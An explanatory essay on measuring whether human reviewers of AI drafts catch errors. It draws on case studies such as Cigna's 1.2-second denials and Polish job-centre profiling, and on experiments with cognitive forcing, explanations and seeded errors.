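Most offices never learn which of their approvals were wrong, so they have to judge their reviewers from the log. Suppose an insurer's log shows that clerks approved 99% of the AI's drafts last year and spent an average of 20 seconds on each. The insurer's manager may take this as proof that the AI is reliable, while a customer's lawyer may take it as proof that the clerks were rubber-stamping. Both could be right, because the AI may have made few mistakes and the clerks might still have approved a wrong draft if they had seen one.

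### Four tests for an approval record

Approval records are most useful alongside an error rate measured by someone outside the review. The rejection rate then limits how many of the errors reviewers could have caught. If an audit finds that 4% of drafts were wrong and the clerks rejected 1%, they stopped at most a quarter of the errors. If an office counts only the errors its clerks report, their catch rate will always appear to be 100%, because the errors they missed are left out.

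Review time can also show that clerks didn't read every file. They can't have done so if the number of drafts, multiplied by the shortest time in which anyone could open a file and read the relevant page, comes to more than the hours they worked. Even when they had enough time, they may have looked without taking much in, as the students who followed the robot's marks on circuit boards seem to have done. Averages can also hide good practice. A clerk who spends one second on each of 95 drafts and a little over six minutes on each of five others averages 20 seconds, and may have picked the right five to read closely.

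Reversals on appeal come from a small and unusual group of cases. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 50 customers appeal and 40 of them win. The insurer was wrong in 80% of the appealed cases, but nobody has looked again at the other 950. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong refusals could be from 4% to 99%. It is probably well below 80%, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal, but some of them are too ill or too busy to do so.

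Rechecking a random sample of approvals avoids that problem. Someone who has enough time and hasn't seen the first decision judges each sampled case again. In the earlier example, about 0.2% of the drafts that Reviewer A approved were wrong, compared with 2% for Reviewer B, who rejected drafts at random. The chance that a sample of 300 approvals would contain no errors is a little over half for A, but only about 1 in 400 for B.

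The office also needs to know how many drafts were wrong before review, because an AI that made few errors would produce a clean sample whoever approved its work. Re-reviewing some rejected drafts supplies the missing figure. If *r* is the share of drafts that reviewers reject, *a* the share of approved drafts that are wrong and *b* the share of rejected drafts that are wrong, the catch rate is

*c* = *r* × *b* / (*r* × *b* + (1 − *r*) × *a*).

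For Reviewer A, *b* is about 79% and the formula gives a catch rate of 90%. For Reviewer B, *a* and *b* are both about 2%, so the catch rate equals the rejection rate, 2.3%. But if only one draft in 2,000 is wrong, 300 approvals will usually contain no errors, and you can't tell from the sample whether the clerks would have noticed one.

### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the health insurer Cigna used a matching program called PXDX, much simpler than modern AI, to check certain cheap tests and treatments against a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. When the two didn't match, one of Cigna's doctors signed the denial, usually in a batch. Company documents show that doctors signed more than 300,000 such denials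 in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers.

The time test can also be done without the 1.2-second figure, using the monthly scorecards Cigna sent its doctors, which list how many of these cases each one handled. If a doctor worked 320 hours in January and February and spent all of them on these cases, the time available per case was as follows.

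| | Denials in two months | Most time possible for each |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 121,000 | 9.5 seconds |
| Another | more than 80,000 | 14 seconds |
| A third | more than 63,000 | 18 seconds |

A doctor could hardly open a patient's file and find the relevant result in nine seconds, let alone do so for every claim over two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. The doctors were therefore rubber-stamping any error that only the patient's file would reveal.

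The denials may still have been correct. Muney says the system identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and a mismatch may sometimes be clear from the billing codes alone. On this defence, people exercised their judgment when they wrote the list, and the doctor's signature added nothing. But a patient who gets a letter signed by a doctor will reasonably assume that the doctor considered their case.

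Appeal results don't reliably show whether a denial was correct. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and ProPublica follows one who did, a physician named Nick van Terheyden. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test as not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed it seven months after the test. Anyone counting results after Cigna's internal appeal would have recorded the denial as correct.

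Cigna probably couldn't have afforded much review at these prices. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is less than ordinary reviews would have cost.

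According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members later sued in California, arguing that the company had failed to investigate claims as state rules require. The share of wrong denials remains unknown, but outside doctors could estimate it by reading a few hundred denied files chosen at random.

### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups, or profiles. It combined eight facts already on file with 16 answers that a clerk entered during an interview. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, while those in the third could get very little. Clerks could change the program's choice, but had to justify their decision only if they did.

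Clerks rarely changed the program's result. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics in which they overrode it in just under one case in 100, and later research put corrections below 4%. The program would have had to be very accurate for clerks to find so little to correct.

An error rate is hard to define here because the law required only that the help suit the person's needs. But a rough estimate is possible because the ministry in charge changed the formula in 2015. The original version aimed to put 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, while the new version aimed for 70% and 15%. The ministry estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed. If each of those people had one suitable profile, either the old formula or the new one assigned the wrong one. The two error rates would then add up to more than 10%, so at least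 one would be above 5%. Under that version, clerks who changed 4% of profiles could have corrected at most four-fifths of the errors, and clerks who changed 1% at most a fifth. The estimate is loose because a person near a boundary might have suited either profile.

Other evidence counts against the idea that clerks agreed because the program was good. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the program used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. Poland's state auditor found the program ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change.

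Given the job centres' complaints, simple trust in the machine is also unlikely to explain the low override rate. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) groups the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The first two are much like the incentives and workloads in the second view's explanation.

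But some clerks who accepted the result had exercised judgment before the program calculated it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that clerks worked around the program without openly correcting it. For example, a clerk who thought someone belonged in the second profile could choose interview answers that would lead to that profile, then accept the recommendation. The log would record agreement, although the clerk had made the decision. An override rate of 1% or 4% therefore understates how often clerks intervened, and nobody knows how many such workarounds there were.

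The government scrapped the system by December 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the program could use. The government had specified the data in a regulation instead. Because the ruling concerned this procedural fault, it doesn't establish how well clerks reviewed the results.

The Polish record shows that clerks accepted nearly all the results of a poor system, but not how many clerks were rubber-stamping and how many had influenced the score beforehand.

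### A Home Office tool that asks for reasons only when staff disagree

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases). It applies fixed rules to recommend the next action for officials to consider in a case, and an official accepts or rejects each recommendation. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group worries that officials with backlogs and targets will accept recommendations because accepting takes less work.

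The Home Office might have a good reason to ask officials to explain why they reject the tool's recommendations, such as finding faulty rules. But the design lets officials accept recommendations without giving reasons, and lawyers quoted in Privacy International's later complaint say they sometimes do. An auditor can read why officials disagreed with the tool, but any rubber-stamping would be among the unexplained acceptances, where a careful official and a careless one could leave the same record.

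The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on whether the department could withhold details of the tool. The Home Office said it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system, and that IPIC doesn't recommend whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. The ICO accepted this account and let the Home Office withhold the details, but the case was not about how carefully officials review recommendations.

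Having to enter the action separately could give staff a second chance to notice a mistake, or it could be routine copying for someone who has already accepted the recommendation. The Home Office's reply doesn't indicate which is happening, because officials could accept almost everything even without a target for acceptances.

Neither side's account includes an acceptance rate, a review time or an error rate, so they don't settle whether officials are rubber-stamping recommendations. The Home Office uses a random sample to check its data and rules every year. It could extend that check by asking officials who haven't seen the original decisions to reassess some of the accepted recommendations. Computer Weekly reported that Privacy International filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO on 18 August 2025, arguing that the Home Office's use of IPIC and another tool breaches privacy law.

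### A law firm whose citation check missed the errors

On 18 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote to a New York bankruptcy judge to apologise for a motion it had filed nine days earlier. The motion contained AI hallucinations and other errors that people appeared to have made.

The firm's lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked and verified completion. In the training, they were told to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to independently check every citation that came from AI, and a separate policy covered the review of legal citations in general. In the letter, the firm admits that its AI policy was not followed and that the citation review also missed the errors.

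Opposing lawyers from Boies Schiller Flexner found the mistakes in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion. The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports about 42 inaccuracies, and the firm's own list corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. These errors got past the firm's review, which may have caught others before filing, so they can't show what share of errors the review caught.

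Many of the letter's corrections change page numbers. Anyone who compared those references with the cited cases could have found the errors, whether a person or an AI had made them. This suggests that in several places nobody made the comparison, not that the AI's inventions were too convincing to detect. The letter doesn't show whether reviewers knowingly skipped the comparison or thought they had made it.

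The firm then re-reviewed all its filings in the case. It found no more errors that it attributed to AI, but it found other mistakes, mostly clerical, in the petition, two other motions and two declarations. Its original review had missed those too. The re-review covered every filing, but only in a case where the firm already knew something had gone wrong, so it can't show whether the motion was a rare lapse or one of many that no opponent had read so closely. To find out, the firm would have to re-check a random selection of filings from its other cases.

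Sullivan & Cromwell said it was considering improvements to its training and review. The firm could already prove who had finished the training, but the letter mentions no similar record of who had opened the cited cases.

### What developers do when they can't read everything

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

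The developers described four kinds of oversight. They set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it while it ran, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched it run, perhaps because they had divided the work into small tasks that finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing the finished code. The review was slow because they hadn't written the code. Also, whenever the agent fixed one fault, they felt they had to check everything again in case the fix had changed something else.

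Developers read the code more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype built only for a demonstration. The second view would predict this difference.

When there was too much to read, developers used four shortcuts. The table adds the errors that each would probably catch or miss.

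| Shortcut | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the work by the agent's plan | A misunderstanding of the task | Code that departs from the plan |
| Relying on tests that the code passes | Faults the tests cover | Faults nobody thought to test for |
| Skimming the code or the agent's summary | Missing files and unnecessary parts | Subtle faults, or a summary that doesn't match the code |
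| Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area | Very little | Faults that take expertise to see |

These shortcuts make review times harder to interpret. A developer who approves code in ten seconds because it passed a thorough set of tests may still be engaged in the review, since a failed test would have changed the decision. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they wouldn't need to look at the code at all. The same defence doesn't apply to Cigna's doctors, who signed without any separate test of the matching program's results.

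Some developers gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, although two of the researchers at first disagreed about whether these were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. The study didn't measure how many errors got through, so it doesn't show which shortcuts are safe. The developers were heavy users of agents, mostly at well-resourced companies, and gave their agents fairly small tasks. People with less experience or longer tasks may manage worse. The interviews also captured only shortcuts the developers knew they were taking.

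One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had "reviewed every line and they looked legit", but also that he was no judge of Go. His approval would pass a check on how long he spent reading, and he may have read every line as he said. He could still have missed any fault that only someone who knew the language would recognise.

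## Can a review step be made to work, and be shown to work?

An insurer that suspects its clerks of rubber-stamping can change what they see and when, what feedback they get on their work, or how much they review. Any of these might raise the catch rate, but the insurer needs more than the ordinary approval log to find out whether it did.

### Making the clerk answer first

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people do some thinking of their own when they make a decision. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In a claims office, the software could hide the AI's draft until the clerk had entered a decision. The clerk would have to open the policy to decide, and would have a reason to look again if the draft disagreed.

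Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Participants with these three designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw suggestions immediately, but they still followed some on meals they would have got right alone.

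People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also did more for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the clerks least inclined to think hard might gain the least. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a document-assessment tool that takes this approach by making reviewers finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's, but the tool's designers haven't measured whether this helps reviewers catch more errors.

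*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much less encouraging trial. In it, 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers describe them as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone wrong.

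Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half had to classify the sound themselves, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer.

| | AI's answer first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the last block | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Mentioned the AI's decline unprompted | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Reported it when asked about changes | 10 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so the first row also shows the share of wrong recommendations each group caught. People who had to answer first did little better than chance. The trial doesn't establish that forcing people to answer first does harm, though. The two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (*p* = 0.037), but an ordinary *t*-test on the last block alone would give a *p*-value of about 0.09. It is safer to conclude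 that forcing brought no visible benefit.

The reason seems to be that participants gave up good answers. In the group that answered first, initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout the trial, and from the second block onwards they were better than the answers people gave after seeing the AI's. Yet people lost confidence in their initial answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. These participants judged each case, but their final decisions didn't depend on that judgment enough to count as engaged review.

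An AI that goes from 90% to zero within 40 recordings is unusual, and a doctor would normally know more about the patient. Still, a rapid collapse ought to be easier to notice than a slow one. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) also report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Recording clerks' first answers also lets a manager track how often they match the AI's. This could reveal that the AI is failing even if no clerk notices and every clerk then changes their answer to match it. Suppose clerks working alone make the right yes-or-no decision 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They will agree with an AI that is 90% accurate on 70% of cases. If its accuracy drops to 50%, they will agree on 50%, and if it drops to zero, on 25%. To limit the extra work, the office could hide the draft on only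 one claim in ten.

### Explanations that people can check

Many AI systems explain their recommendations so that reviewers can spot the faulty ones. In a field experiment led from Harvard Business School, the explanations mostly made people agree with the AI. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, had 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screen 48 real entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw both the recommendation and the reasons for it.

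Evaluators with AI assistance were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. When the AI recommended rejection on a subjective criterion, evaluators who saw its reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. On objective criteria, seeing the reasons made no significant difference. Experts were as easily swayed as non-experts.

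The team's account of whether decisions improved has changed. The conference paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that evaluators who saw AI recommendations, with or without reasons, outperformed those who had no AI help, and that adding reasons did not improve quality further. The revised paper, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Evaluators who also saw reasons rejected more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance. These rejections count as errors only in the sense that the panel disagreed with them, since nobody yet knows which projects will succeed. But both papers found that reasons made evaluators agree with the AI more often without making their decisions better than recommendations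 alone did.

A dermatology experiment with nearly 800 people shows why average accuracy is a poor test of an explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a language model's explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians didn't show this pattern. If an AI is right 98% of the time, explanations with those effects will raise average accuracy while lowering the share of AI errors that reviewers catch, and an office looking at the average would conclude that its review had improved.

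Explanations can also help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the American law-school admission test, along with ChatGPT's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong.

| What people saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
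|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanation followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. But each group had only 20 people, and even the best group left more than half of the errors uncorrected.

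The same kind of explanation did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles, where people had to work out which shape completes a pattern. People who saw the explanation corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers, although the differences between groups on the puzzles could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 27 people, explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate.

The most likely reason for the difference is how easily people could check what they read. A reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question, but a paragraph about shapes may be as hard to follow as the puzzle. Explanations helped with the hard mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study for a similar reason. If a draft refuses a claim because "The power company's notice on page 3 says the outage was planned", the clerk knows where to look and what would prove the draft wrong. If the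 reason is "The circumstances indicate an excluded event", the clerk has nothing specific to check, because that sentence would fit a wrong refusal as well as a right one.

When explanations of AI output are optional, reviewers may leave them unread in the cases where they matter most. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as loan officers and could ask why an AI system rated one borrower as riskier than another. The answer might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. Participants often chose not to see it, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment.

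### Training, feedback and activity logs

Offices often respond to a missed error with a training course. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Doctors with access to accurate AI suggestions averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, while those whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3%. In one case, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing results from a nerve and muscle test that the doctors had never received. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show how much it helped, but the planted errors still lowered the scores of trained doctors.

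Feedback on what a person has just done may work better than general advice. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people practised fractions with an AI assistant that would give the full answer if asked. After each problem, some read a short note describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice and what to watch for next. Those who read the notes asked for the full answer on about 12% of problems, compared with 16% among people who had the assistant but no notes. On a later test without AI, they solved about 66% of problems, compared with 60%. Offering people more points for doing the work themselves had no clear effect on either result.

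The notes drew on a record of what each person had done, so nobody had to notice their own lapses. A claims office could tell a clerk, "You approved the last 30 drafts without opening a policy." That would inform clerks who hadn't realised they were checking less, and warn those who had. However, the participants wanted to pass a test of their own skills, while a clerk with a queue to clear may read the note and carry on as before.

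Such feedback requires knowing which actions go with missed errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people working with a chatbot that gave them planted falsehoods. In a task that involved planning a trip to Copenhagen, people who accepted more falsehoods tended to paste whole paragraphs five or six times a minute without editing. Those who accepted fewer pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes revised the text, and tended to start by reading the task carefully. In another task, some people hesitated for a long time before consulting the chatbot but still accepted its false answer.

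Liu and colleagues found these patterns by using software to sort short stretches of activity into 154 groups, then interpreting the most informative groups by hand. Some patterns come from very few people, and none shows that the behaviour caused the missed errors. An office that wanted to use its logs this way would have to find out which patterns predict missed errors on its own screens.

Logs are best at revealing skipped steps, but a reviewer can complete every step without thinking. In a log of mouse movements, the students who followed a robot's marks on circuit boards would have looked diligent. Clerks who know that the software counts scrolling can scroll without reading.

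### Reviewing fewer cases

Limiting the number of drafts per reviewer changes the job rather than the reviewer. The clerk in the earlier example had seven hours to check 120 drafts, or three and a half minutes each, and caught about 50% of the errors. Allowing six minutes per draft would raise that to 70%, but would take five more hours of staff time a day, at a cost of £200. If 2% of drafts are wrong and each error costs £500, the additional catches save about £234 a day, slightly more than the limit costs. If only 1% are wrong, they save £117 and the insurer loses money.

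Alternatively, software could flag the drafts most likely to be wrong. Suppose 24 of the 120 drafts contain half of the errors. A clerk who spends ten minutes on each of those and just under two on each of the others catches about 59% of all errors in the same seven hours. If the clerk passed the other 96 unread and spent over 17 minutes on each of the 24, they would catch about 48%, slightly fewer than by glancing at all 120. But if the 24 drafts contained 80% of the errors, reading only those would catch about 78%. Whether it makes sense to leave some drafts unread therefore depends on how accurately the software identifies the risky ones.

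Cohen and colleagues tried a simple version of this on their visual puzzles. Their rule accepted the AI's answer when its first choice was much more probable than its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5% because the rule kept many of the AI's right answers that people had overruled. The share of right answers kept rose from 75.8% to 95.0%, while the share of wrong answers corrected fell from 37.5% to 31.2%. The researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so nobody has yet worked under it.

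The office would still need to recheck a random sample of the drafts such a rule skips, to find out whether the rule has stopped working.

It is easier to sort claims by stakes than by risk, because the size of a claim is on the form. If a check costs £4 and catches 70% of mistakes, as before, and the AI is wrong on 0.5% of drafts, a check is worth making only where a mistake would cost more than about £1,143. Mistakes in plans and rules often cost far more than that. If the AI's reading of one exclusion clause decides 300 claims, an hour spent checking the clause protects all 300. Automated checks can enforce simple limits on the drafts that people don't review.

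### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airport security has a routine way to test whether screeners who look at harmless bags all day would notice a dangerous one. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, a message explains that the threat was artificial, and the screener checks the bag again in case it also holds a real one. If the screener misses it, a message points that out. The airport gets a record of hits and misses, and screeners get practice with threats they may never otherwise see.

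A claims office could do the same with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real items. Someone takes a settled claim with a known right answer and changes one fact, so that the policy lapsed a week before the storm, but leaves the draft recommendation to pay unchanged. After the clerk decides, the software withdraws the claim and shows the clerk that the error was planted.

When planted mistakes are used to test a review step, the file must contain the evidence that exposes them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this in a test of AI overseers. Each planted recommendation names a restaurant that breaks exactly one of the user's criteria, and a customer review revealing the problem is always shown. A careful overseer can therefore catch every error, so missing information can't explain a miss.

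A handful of seeds proves very little. If a clerk catches *k* of *n* seeds, write *p* for *k*/*n*. A standard 95% interval for the true catch rate, known as the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Seeds caught | Observed catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

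The difference can determine whether the review is worth having. Suppose 200 of 10,000 ordinary drafts are wrong, the clerk rejects 238, and each rejection reverses the AI's decision. The clerk does more good than harm only if more than half of the rejected drafts are wrong, which requires catching more than 119 of the 200 wrong drafts, or 59.5%. After ten seeds, the true catch rate could easily be above or below that threshold. After 100, the lower end of the interval is 60.4%, just above it.

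One clerk who handles 120 drafts a day, with one in 50 seeded, will see 100 seeds in about two months. Checking them takes around 14 minutes a day at six minutes each, plus the time to write them. Ten clerks together would see 100 seeds in about four days, but the result is an office average, which is a poor guide to any one clerk. If the clerks differ a lot, that average is also less precise than the table indicates. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, an office needs about 93 seeds before the change and 93 after it.

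Seeding can also improve the review it measures. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, and a clerk who knows that any draft might be a test has more reason to open the file. The measured catch rate therefore applies while the seeding continues. An office that stops after one good test shouldn't assume that its clerks are still catching 70% of errors a year later.

### How seeded errors can mislead

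The easiest mistake in testing reviewers is to plant errors that are easier to spot than the AI's real ones. Suppose clerks catch 95% of obvious errors and 45% of errors that come with a plausible reason. If half of the planted errors are obvious but only a tenth of the real ones are, the clerks will catch 70% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones.

Seeds are more realistic when they are based on mistakes that customers, auditors or appeal panels have found, but they still leave out mistakes that nobody has found, which may be the hardest to catch. An independent audit of approved drafts can show whether clerks catch real mistakes as often as seeded ones. If 2% of drafts are wrong and clerks really catch 90% of them, about 0.2% of approved drafts should be wrong. If the audit finds that 1.5% are wrong, the seeds are too easy or the clerks have learned to recognise them.

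Clerks could quickly learn to recognise seeds, the errors planted to test them. Seeds might arrive at the same time each morning, reuse a customer's name or contain a spelling the AI never uses. A clerk who knows these signs can stop every seed and approve everything else unread, and the office will still record a high catch rate. Fresh seeds written by someone outside the team make this harder. A sudden drop in the catch rate when a new batch arrives would suggest that clerks had been recognising the old one.

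Staff may reasonably object to being deceived by their employer. In the heart-sound trial, participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. Employees can't refuse to take part so easily. The office can at least announce that some drafts contain planted errors, without revealing which ones, and say what it will do with the results. Clerks who know this can still miss a planted error, so the test keeps most of its value.

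Using the results to punish individuals would be unfair, because a clerk whose true catch rate is 70% will, by chance, catch five or fewer of ten seeded errors about 15% of the time. Disciplining everyone who scored that low would also give clerks a strong reason to warn each other about the seeded errors.

A seeded claim can do damage if it is processed as a real one, and it is harder to contain than an artificial gun, which exists only on the screener's monitor, or the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, which existed only on the testers' screens. If the clerk approves the claim, the payment system might send money. If the clerk refers it, the panel might spend an hour on it, and a conscientious clerk might telephone the customer. The software should give each seed a mark that clerks can't see but every later system can read, and block payments and letters. The mark also has to keep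 seeds out of the claims statistics and any data the AI company uses for training, or the AI may learn that a lapsed policy is valid.

### Which repairs change decisions

Explanations that people could check against the question produced the clearest improvement in catching errors, though the experiment was very small and used logic questions. Giving reviewers more time per case should help wherever the file contains the evidence, and the insurer can calculate what that time costs. Letting software decide the cases where its confidence is high can also improve decisions, mainly by stopping people from overruling correct answers. Cognitive forcing has helped people choosing ingredients but not people classifying heart sounds, so an office should test it on its own work before making it a rule. Feedback on how people use AI has changed what learners do, but it has not yet been shown to help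 reviewers catch more errors.

Activity logs, random rechecks and a record of first answers can show that clerks are skipping files or that the AI has got worse, but they improve decisions only when somebody acts on that evidence. Seeded errors give the most direct evidence of the catch rate and may also make clerks more careful, though each office would have to measure how much. Clerks who catch 40% of errors in a seeded test will probably catch about 40% next month too, unless the manager shortens the queue, changes what the drafts show or takes the decision away from them.
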